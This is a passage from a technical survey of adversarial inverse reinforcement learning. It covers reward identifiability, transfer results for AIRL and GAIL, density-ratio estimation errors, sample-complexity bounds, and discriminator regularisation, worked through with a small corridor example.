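Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of possible rewards for an expert with an entropy bonus. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

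$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a] + v(s).$$

Setting $v = 0$ gives AIRL's advantage when $\lambda = 1$, and setting $v$ to the true value function gives the true reward. In the corridor, a reward has six numbers, one for each button in each cell. The two probabilities in each cell must sum to 1, so the expert's policy supplies only three independent numbers and leaves the reward with three degrees of freedom.

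Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. More demonstrations or a perfect estimate of the density ratio would therefore not reduce this ambiguity.

### The conditions for recovering the reward

In the split that Fu and colleagues built into the discriminator, the score is

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where training adjusts both $g$ and $h$. The hope is that $h$ absorbs the potential and leaves the reward in $g$. Kang's lecture note sets out in full the conditions under which this works:

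1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. So do $g$ and $h$.
3. The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a state leads to one particular next state.
4. The environment is *decomposable*. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Chains of links must connect all the states, and every state must be reachable in one step from somewhere.
5. Training reaches an exact optimum, at which $f = \log\pi_E$ for every possible transition.

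Then, for some constant $c$, $h$ equals the expert's value function plus $c$, and $g$ equals the true reward plus $(1-\gamma)c$.

Let $\Delta(s)$ be the error in $h$ and $\delta(s)$ the error in $g$. The true reward and value function also add up to $\log\pi_E$, so subtracting one equation from the other gives $\delta(s) + \gamma\Delta(s') - \Delta(s) = 0$ for every transition. If two states can both follow $s$, they must therefore have the same $\Delta$. The chains of links extend this to all states, so $\Delta$ is constant, and so is $\delta$.

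The corridor meets the conditions. Cell 1 can lead to cells 1 and 2, and cell 2 can lead to cells 1 and 3, so all three are linked. At an exact optimum, $f$ takes these values:

| Cell | Button | Next cell | Expert's probability | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0.329 | −1.112 |
| 1 | Right | 2 | 0.671 | −0.399 |
| 2 | Left | 1 | 0.149 | −1.904 |
| 2 | Right | 3 | 0.851 | −0.161 |
| 3 | Left | 2 | 0.263 | −1.335 |
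| 3 | Right | 3 | 0.737 | −0.305 |

If we set $h$ to 0 in cell 1, then $0.9\,h(2)$ must be 0.713, because the two rows for cell 1 differ only in the next cell. This gives $h(2) = 0.79$, and the rows for cell 2 similarly give $h(3) = 1.94$. Substituting these into the formula for $f$ gives $g = (-1.11, -1.11, -0.11)$, which is the true reward $(0,0,1)$ minus 1.11 in every cell. An agent retrained on $g$ in the rewired corridor earns the full 5.63.

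Setting $h$ to 0 in cell 1 was arbitrary, and another value would have shifted all three values of $g$ by the same constant. The theorem does not determine this constant. It makes no difference in the corridor, because the agent never leaves, but when episodes can end, adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy, as in the looping example of Kostrikov and colleagues.

### When a condition fails

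Suppose that pressing a button takes effort, so the true reward depends on the action. If $g$ depends only on the state, it cannot represent that effort. But if $g$ may also depend on the action, then for any $h$ there is a $g$ that gives $f = \log\pi_E$ exactly, so the reward is ambiguous again. Cao and colleagues show that for some experts, no state-only reward fits the behaviour. They suggest using least squares to choose the value function that comes closest.

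The three-state example of Fu and colleagues isn't decomposable. A and B are linked because S can lead to either, but S isn't linked to them because both lead only to S. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can add 4.5 to the reward in S and subtract 5 in both A and B without changing the expert's behaviour, because the agent always alternates between S and one of the others. The rewards in S, A and B change from 0, 1 and −1 to 4.5, −4 and −6. If button b is then changed to keep the agent in S, the agent should still alternate between S and A under the true reward, but stay in S forever under the altered one. Fu and colleagues note that an environment is decomposable if every state has an action that stays put and the agent can get from any state to any other.

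Stochastic dynamics cause two separate problems. The first is that $f$ depends on the state the agent reaches after acting, while $\log\pi_E$ doesn't. If an action can lead to several states, $f$ can't equal $\log\pi_E$ unless $h$ is the same in all of them. Otherwise, they can match only on average.

The second problem remains even with a match on average. For example, suppose there are three states, A, B and C. In each, a safe button leads to B, and a risky button leads to A or C with equal probability. All the states are linked, but if we subtract 1 from the reward in A and add 1 to the reward in C, the expert behaves exactly as before, since the risky button leads to both equally often. So we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the expert prefers A or C.

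Cao and colleagues show that a reward that depends only on the state is identifiable up to a constant if and only if every non-constant function of the state has, in at least one state, an expected next value that depends on the action. For deterministic dynamics, this reduces to the condition on links. They also criticise the original condition for leaving the role of actions unclear. Their example is an environment where every transition is possible but there is only one action. The environment is decomposable, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Kang adds that versions of AIRL which average $h$ over predicted next states solve the first problem with random dynamics but not the second.

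### How well AIRL's rewards transferred

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. They first used environments with 16 states, 4 actions, random transition probabilities, and a reward of 1 in a single state. When $g$ depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it under new transition probabilities was optimal. When $g$ could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the new policy did only slightly better than a random one. The theorem doesn't cover the state-only success because the dynamics were not deterministic, but transition probabilities drawn independently for each action almost always meet the condition of Cao and colleagues.

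The next test was a maze in which a moving point had to pass to the left of a wall during training and to the right of it afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The GAIL policy, carried over unchanged, scored −29.9. The method that used a discriminator for whole paths scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only reward.

In the third test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

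| Source of the new policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trained on the whole-path method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trained on the whole-path method's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, carried over without retraining | −58.8 |

The ant trained on AIRL's reward learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, while the alternatives failed to move forward at all. It still reached only 41% of the score that the same optimiser, TRPO, achieved with the true reward. So the recovered reward either differed from the true one in important ways or was harder to learn from, and we can't tell which from the scores. The comparison with GAIL mostly shows that a fixed policy can't adapt to a new body, since GAIL has no final reward to retrain on.

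Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards also lowered its scores when the environment stayed the same. On the half-cheetah, it scored 892 with a state-only reward, less than half its score with a state-action reward. On the intact ant, its score fell from 1,239 to 1,089.

### A disputed condition for transfer

Later researchers often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Several groups had replaced TRPO with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which reuses old data and gives the learner an entropy bonus. The paper finds that SAC improves imitation, but argues that it leaves an extra term in the recovered reward. This term depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old environment. The paper recommends learning the reward with *proximal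 policy optimisation* and using SAC only to train the new policy.

The extra term arises because the proof assumes an expert who maximises reward alone and a learner who also gets an entropy bonus. If both get the bonus, as in the analysis of Fu and colleagues, the term cancels. The recommendation could still be good in practice, but this argument supports it only for experts who maximise reward alone.

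*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) replaces decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let $\mathbf{P}$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, and let $n$ be the number of states. They claim that the reward can be recovered if and only if $\mathbf{P} - I$ has rank $n-1$, meaning that all but one of its rows are linearly independent. Since the transition probabilities are usually unknown, they treat each row of $\mathbf{P}$ as drawn uniformly from all possible distributions. They then use random matrix theory to show that the condition holds with high probability in large environments. They conclude that the limits on transfer come from the variance of the reinforcement-learning algorithm and are not inherent in AIRL.

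But the rank condition is neither sufficient nor necessary. It holds for any expert who can eventually get from every state to every other. The expert with the safe and risky buttons can do this, and nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it prefers A or C. For the other direction, we can use the matrix that Zhang, Liu and colleagues give as a case where recovery fails:

$$\mathbf{P} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

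Suppose there are three states, and an agent in the first or third stays there forever. The middle state has three actions, each leading to a different state, and the expert chooses them equally often. The expert's transition matrix $\mathbf{P}$ then gives $\mathbf{P}-I$ rank 1. The dynamics are deterministic and all the states are linked, so the recovery theorem applies and the reward is identifiable up to a constant. The rank condition gives the wrong answer because $\mathbf{P}$ averages over the expert's actions, whereas the evidence about the reward comes from comparing them. The algebraic proof also sets the error in the reward to zero when solving for the potential, although the proof is supposed to determine that error.

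Under Cao and colleagues' condition, the reward would usually be recoverable if the transition probabilities were drawn at random for each action. This offers little reassurance about a robot, because its next position is always close to its last one, so its transitions are not random in this way. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend their analysis to cases where some obstacles are known, but they still test the same rank.

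### What would settle the reward

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare the rewards that fit the data with those acceptable for a given purpose in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If every reward that fits is acceptable, the ambiguity is harmless. Every reward in the family of Cao and colleagues is acceptable for retraining an agent in the original corridor, since each produces the expert's policy. In the rewired corridor, these rewards lead to different policies.

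Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous. AIRL's optimal $f$ depends only on the expert's policy, so no processing of $f$ can recover the true reward without additional assumptions or data. If the reward may depend on the next state, the data also don't constrain it at all for transitions that are impossible in the original environment. A change to the environment may make these transitions possible, such as pressing left in cell 1 and arriving in cell 2.

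Kang prefers an alternative assumption from econometrics, that we know the reward of one action in every state. The other rewards then follow, even when they depend on the action and the dynamics are random. Suppose we know that pressing left in cell 1 has zero reward. The expert does so with probability 0.329 and stays in cell 1, so the cell's value $V$ satisfies $V = 0.9V + 1.112$, which gives $V = 11.12$. The known rewards in the other cells give those cells' values, and the values then give every other reward. In a classic application to bus engines, the known action is replacing the engine, whose price is on record. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction. This is reasonable for explaining behaviour in one environment, but if the assumed reward is wrong, the method returns a different reward function from the family that fits the expert perfectly, and it may fail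 when the environment changes.

More data of the same kind would not help. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves finite-sample guarantees, but only for one reward, which it selects from the family by least squares. With more demonstrations, the estimate approaches that reward, whether or not it is the expert's.

Observing the same expert in a second environment can help. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough, even when the reward depends on the action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies this idea. The original and rewired corridors differ enough, so an observer who knew the expert's exact button probabilities in both could recover all six rewards, up to a shared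 constant, by solving linear equations for the values of the cells. Cao and colleagues warn that if these equations are nearly degenerate, as they are when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

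## How does a density-estimation error become a reward error?

Small errors in an estimated policy can cause large reward errors, even in a single environment. In adversarial imitation, an error can grow when the learner turns the classifier's output into a reward, when it optimises that reward, and when the new policy supplies the data for the next fit.

### Confident discriminators give unreliable rewards

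The log ratio is $\ell = \log D - \log(1-D)$, and its slope is $1/(D(1-D))$. A small error $dD$ in the discriminator's output therefore changes the reward by about

$$d\ell \approx \frac{dD}{D(1-D)}.$$

The slope is 4 at $D = 0.5$ and grows without limit as $D$ approaches 0 or 1. The table shows how much an increase of 0.01 in $D$ adds to each of the three common rewards.

| Change in $D$ | $\ell$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ |
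|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Small errors in the discriminator's output $D$ have little effect on GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, when $D$ is near 0, as it is where the expert rarely goes, but they have a large effect when $D$ is near 1. AIRL's log ratio, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, is sensitive to these errors in both cases. Early in training, most outputs are near 0 or 1 because the expert's policy and the learner's are easy to tell apart.

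Training the discriminator does little to correct these errors. If the right output at some pair is 0.98 and the discriminator gives 0.99, the reward is off by 0.70, but the expected loss is only 0.004 above its minimum. The same reward error at a pair where the right output is 0.50 would raise the loss by 0.061, about fifteen times as much. So a discriminator can have a loss close to the minimum and still give a reward that is far off.

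Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing doesn't avoid the problem. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires et al., 2026) points out that small density errors can cause large ratio errors where the denominator is close to zero. For example, if the learner's density at a pair is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, the estimated ratio is half its true value. The same absolute error on a density of 0.1 changes the ratio by 1%.

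### Actions missing from the demonstrations

Suppose an expert takes an action 5% of the time in some state, and the demonstrations contain 16 visits to that state. The action is missing from all 16 with probability $0.95^{16} = 0.44$. Its observed frequency is then zero, so its estimated log-probability is minus infinity, while the true value is −3.00. If the action appears exactly once, which has probability 0.37, the estimate is −2.77, which is quite accurate.

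If the expert takes an action on 5% of its visits to a state, the data must include 90 visits to that state to have a 99% chance of showing the action at all. Estimating the action's log-probability with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,900 visits, or 190,000 recorded steps if the expert spends 1% of its time in that state.

This matters most for AIRL, whose ideal score is $\log\pi_E$. A neural network doesn't output minus infinity, but if nothing in the expert's data resembles the missing action, the data set no lower bound on its score, and longer training keeps lowering it. The size of the penalty then depends on the number of gradient steps and the network's regularisation, and is a poor measure of how much the expert dislikes the action. If the network generalises from similar states, the score instead reflects what the expert did in those states, and may be wrong.

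### Too little overlap

A ratio is also hard to estimate when the expert and the learner rarely visit the same places. Suppose the expert makes a robot walk at between 0 and 1 metres per second, while the learner's robot runs at between 3 and 4. Two classifiers with log-odds $20(2-x)$ and $20(2.5-x)$ at speed $x$ both have a loss below 0.0001 on every training example. But at a speed of 2.25, the first gives a reward of −5 and the second gives +5. Both still reward slowing down, but a more flexible network might not do so at speeds between the two sets of data.

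Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the *density-chasm problem*. In their experiments, it appeared whenever the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats. To isolate the cause, they used two Gaussians, one a million times narrower than the other, and a classifier of the correct form with a single parameter, which they fitted by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the value that best fit the data was still far from the true one, so sampling error was enough to cause the failure. In the range they tested, an exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly.

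In this example, the divergence from the narrow curve to the wide one is only about 13 nats, so a divergence below 20 nats does not guarantee a good estimate.

The large gap between the expert's and learner's distributions also helps explain why Fu and colleagues had so much trouble with discriminators that classify whole paths. The divergence between the two adds up along a path. If the expert presses right with probability 0.9 in every state and the learner with probability 0.5, each step contributes 0.37 nats, and the total passes 20 nats after 55 steps. The gap is much smaller for a discriminator that classifies single steps.

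Rhodes and colleagues address this by creating a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, estimating the ratio of each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the results. In the bell-curve example, this method did better with 100 samples than the single classifier did with 100,000. However, each classifier is trained on only one pair of datasets, while the final estimate applies all of them to the same point, which may be unlike the data some of them were trained on. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments, but they say it needs more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) takes a related approach using multinomial logistic regression, which handles more than two classes at once.

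### Reinforcement learning finds the overestimates

A policy that chooses the actions with the highest estimated reward tends to choose ones whose reward is overestimated, even when the errors average zero. Suppose ten actions have the same true reward, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates exceeds the true reward by 0.77 on average. With a hundred actions, the average excess is 1.25.

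A policy update depends on the average reward that a changed policy would earn. When the reward is the log ratio, this is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the log ratio between the expert and the *old* policy. Amalanshu and colleagues call this an *expected log density ratio* and list occupancy matching in imitation learning as one example. They prove that it is hard to estimate from $N$ samples even when the ratio is known exactly. If a method's 99% confidence intervals are valid whatever distribution the samples come from, then at least 92% of the time their width is at least the sum of the two KL divergences between expert and old policy, divided by $N$.

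That minimum is small in practice. If the two divergences sum to 40 nats, it is 0.04 for a thousand samples. A companion result, closer to the learner's situation, assumes exact knowledge of the new policy's visits but only samples from the expert and the old policy. The minimum width then grows with the new policy's divergence from both. A third theorem, in which the minimum shrinks only with the logarithm of $N$, can't be correct as stated. If the expert and the old policy are identical, the log ratio is zero everywhere and so is its average, but the formula can still give a large minimum width.

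Adversarial imitation corrects some of the overestimates. When the policy visits an overrated pair more often, that pair makes up more of the learner's samples, and the next discriminator lowers its reward. However, this corrects errors only in the learner's half of the ratio. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, describe this coupling as a central difficulty: the learner's data change with the policy, while the reward learner uses the same finite set of demonstrations throughout. A pair that is overrepresented in the demonstrations by chance remains so in every round, and its reward stops attracting the policy only once the policy also visits it too often.

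*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this lowers the agent's reward. The expert's first action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the agent then stays there for the rest of the episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each later step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Another first action, which the expert never takes, makes state 2 more likely.

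Suppose there are 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, and by chance 55 of them end up in state 2, one standard deviation above the average. A learner can match this only by sometimes taking the wrong first action, which creates a mismatch on one step but improves the match on the other 99. The learner then loses 0.05 per step, or about 5 points out of the expert's 49.5. Behaviour cloning would lose nothing, since the expert took the same action every time.

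### Random errors, systematic errors and a moving target

The overrepresentation of state 2 is a *random error*, meaning that another set of demonstrations would have produced a different error. More demonstrations reduce it, but more rounds of training or averaging the discriminators from many rounds does not, because every round uses the same demonstrations. Averaging does reduce the random error from the learner's samples, which are new in each round.

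A *systematic error* remains even with unlimited data. It occurs, for example, if the discriminator's network is too simple to represent the true ratio or if a faulty sensor distorts the recorded actions. Replaying old data, as Fu and colleagues did, can also cause it, because the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of past policies instead of the current one. Suppose both the expert and the current policy visit a pair with density 0.3, but the mixture visits it with density 0.1. The correct log ratio is 0, but an ordinary discriminator trained on the mixture would output 1.10, however many samples it had.

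Finally, the correct ratio changes whenever the policy does, which can prevent convergence even if every estimate is perfect. Suppose an expert goes left half the time and right half the time, and the learner currently goes left 60% of the time. The log ratio is −0.18 for left and 0.22 for right, so a learner that fully optimises this reward will always go right. In the next round, the log ratio is −0.69 for right and plus infinity for left, so the learner switches to always going left, and it continues to alternate forever.

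*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) notes that a policy that fully optimises each new reward, with no entropy bonus, will typically jump around like this without settling. The average of all the learner's policies can still be close to the expert, as it is here, but the learner then has to keep the old policies and choose among them at random. Collecting more data would not stop the alternation. Limiting how far the policy or the reward can move in one round might stop it, but would not fix a faulty sensor.

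Some methods work entirely from recorded data, so the discriminator doesn't have to track a changing policy. In *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator once, before any policy learning, to separate expert data from a larger collection that includes it. The log-odds then serve as a fixed reward. Because the collection includes the expert data, the ratio of expert density to collection density has an upper limit. If the expert contributed one trajectory in a hundred, all of equal length, the ratio is at most 100 and its logarithm at most 4.6. The logarithm still has no lower limit, and no new data arrive to correct a bad fit. The method also uses a second density ratio from a related environment and gives more weight to whichever ratio has the lower estimated error.

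### How many demonstrations does a good policy need?

Most theory about adversarial imitation avoids density ratios by comparing expected returns. Swamy and colleagues (2021) define the *imitation gap* as the difference in return between the expert and the learner, $J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)$. The true reward is unknown, but if it belongs to some class $\mathcal{R}$, the gap can't exceed the worst case over that class:

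$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big(J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big).$$

The adversary looks for the reward under which the learner performs worst. If rewards are bounded, the return under any one of them is an average of bounded numbers, which is much easier to estimate than a log ratio.

If the expert's averages are known exactly, a learner that reduces the worst-case difference to $\epsilon$ per step loses at most $O(\epsilon T)$ over an episode of $T$ steps. Methods that compare actions only in the expert's own states, such as behaviour cloning, can lose on the order of $\epsilon T^2$. Swamy and colleagues show why with an example in which the agent can step off a cliff and can't climb back. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the learner steps off at the start with probability 0.1. Averaged over the expert's states, its actions are wrong only 0.1% of the time, but it loses about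 10 points on average. An adversary that also compares the states the learner visits would detect the error, because the learner spends an average of a tenth of its time at the bottom.

With a finite number of demonstrations, the comparison is less favourable to adversarial methods. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied environments with finitely many states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and rewards between 0 and 1. They proved that cloning a deterministic expert from $N$ demonstrations has an expected gap of at most order $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$, and that no method can do better in the worst case without knowing the environment, even if it can ask the expert for advice during its $N$ episodes. For learners that match the expert's observed averages, Swamy and colleagues (2022) proved an upper bound of order $T\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/N}$ and gave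 a two-state example in which the gap can be of order $T/\sqrt{N}$.

With 100 states and 100 steps, and ignoring constant factors, the upper bounds are as follows.

| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Matching the expert's averages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

No policy can lose more than 100 points here, so the bound for cloning is uninformative with 10,000 demonstrations. Matching is better when data are scarce because it keeps the learner near the expert's states, but with plentiful data cloning is better because it never takes a wrong action just to reproduce a chance imbalance. For learners that know the environment's transition probabilities, Rajaraman and colleagues developed an algorithm that copies the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations and matches distributions elsewhere. This gives an additional bound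 of order $|\mathcal{S}|T^{3/2}/N$, or 0.1 with a million demonstrations.

These worst-case results are far more pessimistic than experience with GAIL, which matched the half-cheetah expert using four demonstrations. They are more useful for showing how the gap changes with more data or longer episodes than for deciding how much data to collect.

### A richer discriminator needs more data

Counting states doesn't work for a robot whose state is a list of continuous measurements. The discriminator's flexibility matters instead. An unrestricted discriminator can separate any two finite samples of continuous data, even from the same policy, because no point appears in both. The estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum of 0.69, however good the learner is.

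Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, therefore analyse discriminators from a restricted class $\mathcal{D}$, and compare their average output on the expert's data with that on the learner's. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal{D}}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{approximation}+\text{estimation}+\text{optimisation}\big).$$

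The approximation error is the smallest difference from the demonstrations that any policy available to the learner can achieve, and the optimisation error is how much larger the difference is when training stops. The estimation error comes from having only $m$ state-action pairs from each policy. It includes a measure of how well functions in $\mathcal{D}$ can fit random labels and the term $12\Delta\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/m}$, where $\Delta$ is the largest output a discriminator can have.

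The factor $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the smallest total weight needed to write the true reward as a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant. A richer class $\mathcal{D}$ makes this factor smaller but the estimation error larger. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only constant functions, the measured difference between any two policies is zero, however badly the learner performs. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because a sum of constants can't represent a non-constant reward.

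The bound scales with the discount factor as $1/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the corresponding bound for cloning, but its constants are large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$, and both $\Delta$ and $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal{D}}$ equal to 1, returns can't exceed 10, yet it takes about 53,000 pairs to bring the term with the factor of 12 alone below 1.

Later results also cover exploration in an unknown environment. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of published guarantees, methods for general function classes without regularisation need numbers of demonstrations and learner episodes that both grow as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is now the permitted gap, so halving the gap takes four times as many of each. With a finite set of states and a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations can grow as $1/\epsilon$ instead. Zhou and colleagues prove the $1/\epsilon$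 rate for both demonstrations and episodes, but for a regularised objective.

### A good policy with a wrong reward

These bounds all concern the policy, and a small imitation gap doesn't imply an accurate reward. Once the learner in the game matches the expert, every reward gives the two policies the same return, so the adversary's objective doesn't favour any reward over another. Even the zero reward, Ng and Russell's degenerate case, exactly solves the unregularised game.

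Estimating the reward also takes more data than estimating the policy. Rajaraman and colleagues note that when an expert chooses actions at random, the observed action frequencies have an error of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|/N}$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. Yet a policy that copies those frequencies has an expected gap in return of order $|\mathcal{S}|T^2\log(N)/N$, which shrinks much faster. In states that appear in the data, the frequencies are too high in some datasets and too low in others, and the effects on return cancel on average. Errors in the logarithms of the frequencies don't cancel in this way. If an action with a 5% probability is missing from the data, its absence barely lowers the copied policy's return, but its estimated reward is minus infinity.

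The corridor shows how an error in one state's action frequencies affects the reward that AIRL's method recovers. The expert with an entropy bonus presses left in cell 2 with probability 0.149. In 16 visits to that cell, the demonstrations have a 21% chance of containing exactly one left press, which gives an estimate of 0.0625. If the estimates for cells 1 and 3 are exact, a policy cloned from these frequencies earns 6.00, more than the expert's 5.63, because it reaches cell 3 sooner, so the imitation gap shows no loss from the error.

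But solving for the reward in cells 1 and 2 as before gives −1.11 and −1.98, although the true values are equal. The two buttons in cell 3 now imply different rewards for that cell, 1.11 and 2.07 higher than cell 1's, when the correct difference is 1. No state-only reward fits all six estimates, and a real training run would spread the discrepancy over the three cells in a way that depends on the loss. In a building with a second route to cell 3, an agent trained on a reward with this penalty on cell 2 might take a slower detour to avoid it, although the expert had no aversion to that cell.

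## What do the common remedies fix?

Most remedies restrict the discriminator so that it is less able to overfit a small set of demonstrations. This reduces random error but can add systematic error, because the restricted discriminator may miss real differences between the expert and the learner. Judging a remedy therefore requires knowing which differences it hides as well as which errors it removes.

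### Limiting the slope

A function is *Lipschitz-continuous* if its output never changes by more than some constant times the distance between two inputs. The usual way to push a discriminator towards this is a *gradient penalty*, which adds to its loss the term

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(s,a)\rVert-k)^2\big].$$

Here $\nabla D$ is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the state and action, $k$ is the target slope, often 1, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The original version measures the slope at random points on straight lines between expert and learner samples. *Spectral normalisation* instead rescales each of the network's weight matrices so that no matrix can increase the distance between two inputs.

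In the earlier example of a walking expert and a running learner, two classifiers with slopes of 20 fitted the data almost perfectly but gave rewards of −5 and +5 at a speed of 2.25. If we cut both slopes to 1, their log-odds become $2-x$ and $2.5-x$, and the rewards at 2.25 shrink to −0.25 and +0.25. With speeds spread evenly over each range, the average losses are 0.21 and 0.23, a difference we can detect even in a small sample. So a slope limit helps when the expert and the learner rarely visit the same places.

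Limiting the reward's slope also prevents the reward from changing quickly where it should. Suppose the expert often walks 0.1 metres from a ledge but never steps over it. If the slope of the log-odds can't exceed 1 per metre, reaching the ledge lowers the reward by at most 0.1. But the penalty as written limits the slope of $D$ rather than that of the log-odds. Where $D = 0.99$, a slope of 1 in $D$ is a slope of about 100 in the log-odds, so AIRL's reward can stay steep where it is most sensitive to error.

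*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) explains why steep rewards are especially harmful to *off-policy* learners, which reuse stored experience. These learners train a network to predict the value of each action, using as the target the reward plus the network's own prediction for a later step. A narrow peak in the reward enters these targets directly and creates a peak in the predicted values, which the policy then moves towards. A learner that summed rewards over long stretches of experience would dilute the peak. Even a correctly placed peak can cause this problem, so a smoother reward may help the optimiser without being more accurate.

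The experiments covered six simulated control tasks, with at most ten demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. Without a gradient penalty, the off-policy learner earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly. Adding *label smoothing*, which replaces the training targets of 0 and 1 with softer ones, helped considerably, but the learner remained far below the expert. With the penalty, it came close to the expert, and the other techniques added little. On-policy GAIL, which uses only data from its current policy, did not need the penalty. It learned faster without the penalty on the half-cheetah and the ant, but faster with it on the other three robots tested, including the humanoid.

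### A comparison of half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, disputed the claim that off-policy learners need a gradient penalty. They built one program with more than 50 choices, including four reinforcement-learning algorithms and seven discriminator regularisers, and trained over 500,000 agents with it. The ten tasks included walking robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that opens doors and hammers nails. To compare two options, they drew all the other settings at random and took the 95th percentile of the scores for each option, which is roughly the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

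Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties came close behind, level with two standard supervised-learning methods: *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and *weight decay*, which shrinks the network's weights. Regularisation mattered on the humanoid and hand tasks, but agents learned very well on the four easiest robots with no explicit regulariser.

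The two studies differ partly because Blondé and colleagues kept one set of hyperparameters, while Orsini and colleagues tuned the regulariser together with everything else. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such a low rate acts as a regulariser. Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. Smoothness may well be necessary, but the gradient penalty is only one way to get it. The need for smoothness is hard to test because almost anything that weakens a network also makes it smoother.

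The demonstrations mattered as much as the regulariser. On the door and hammer tasks, agents gained more from regularisation and from smaller discriminators when they learned from humans than when they learned from a trained agent. Agents that learned from humans also did better when the discriminator saw only states and not actions. Orsini and colleagues suggest this is because the humans could stop when they judged the task finished, while every agent had to act for exactly 200 steps. The agent therefore often had to make the same movement at a different speed. A discriminator that sees actions penalises this difference, which the agent can't remove, so hiding the actions can help.

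All these scores are returns under the task's true reward, averaged over training. They measure how quickly a good policy emerges, but not whether the learned reward matches the true one or transfers to another environment.

### Limiting information, and damping the game

A *variational discriminator bottleneck* limits how much information about its input the discriminator can use in its decision. The standard measure of this is *mutual information*, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of it. With equal numbers of expert and learner samples, a classifier needs all 0.69 nats to label every sample correctly. If the bottleneck lets through only 0.1 nats, the average loss can't fall below $0.69-0.1 = 0.59$, however different the two policies are. The discriminator stays uncertain, which keeps its rewards from becoming extreme.

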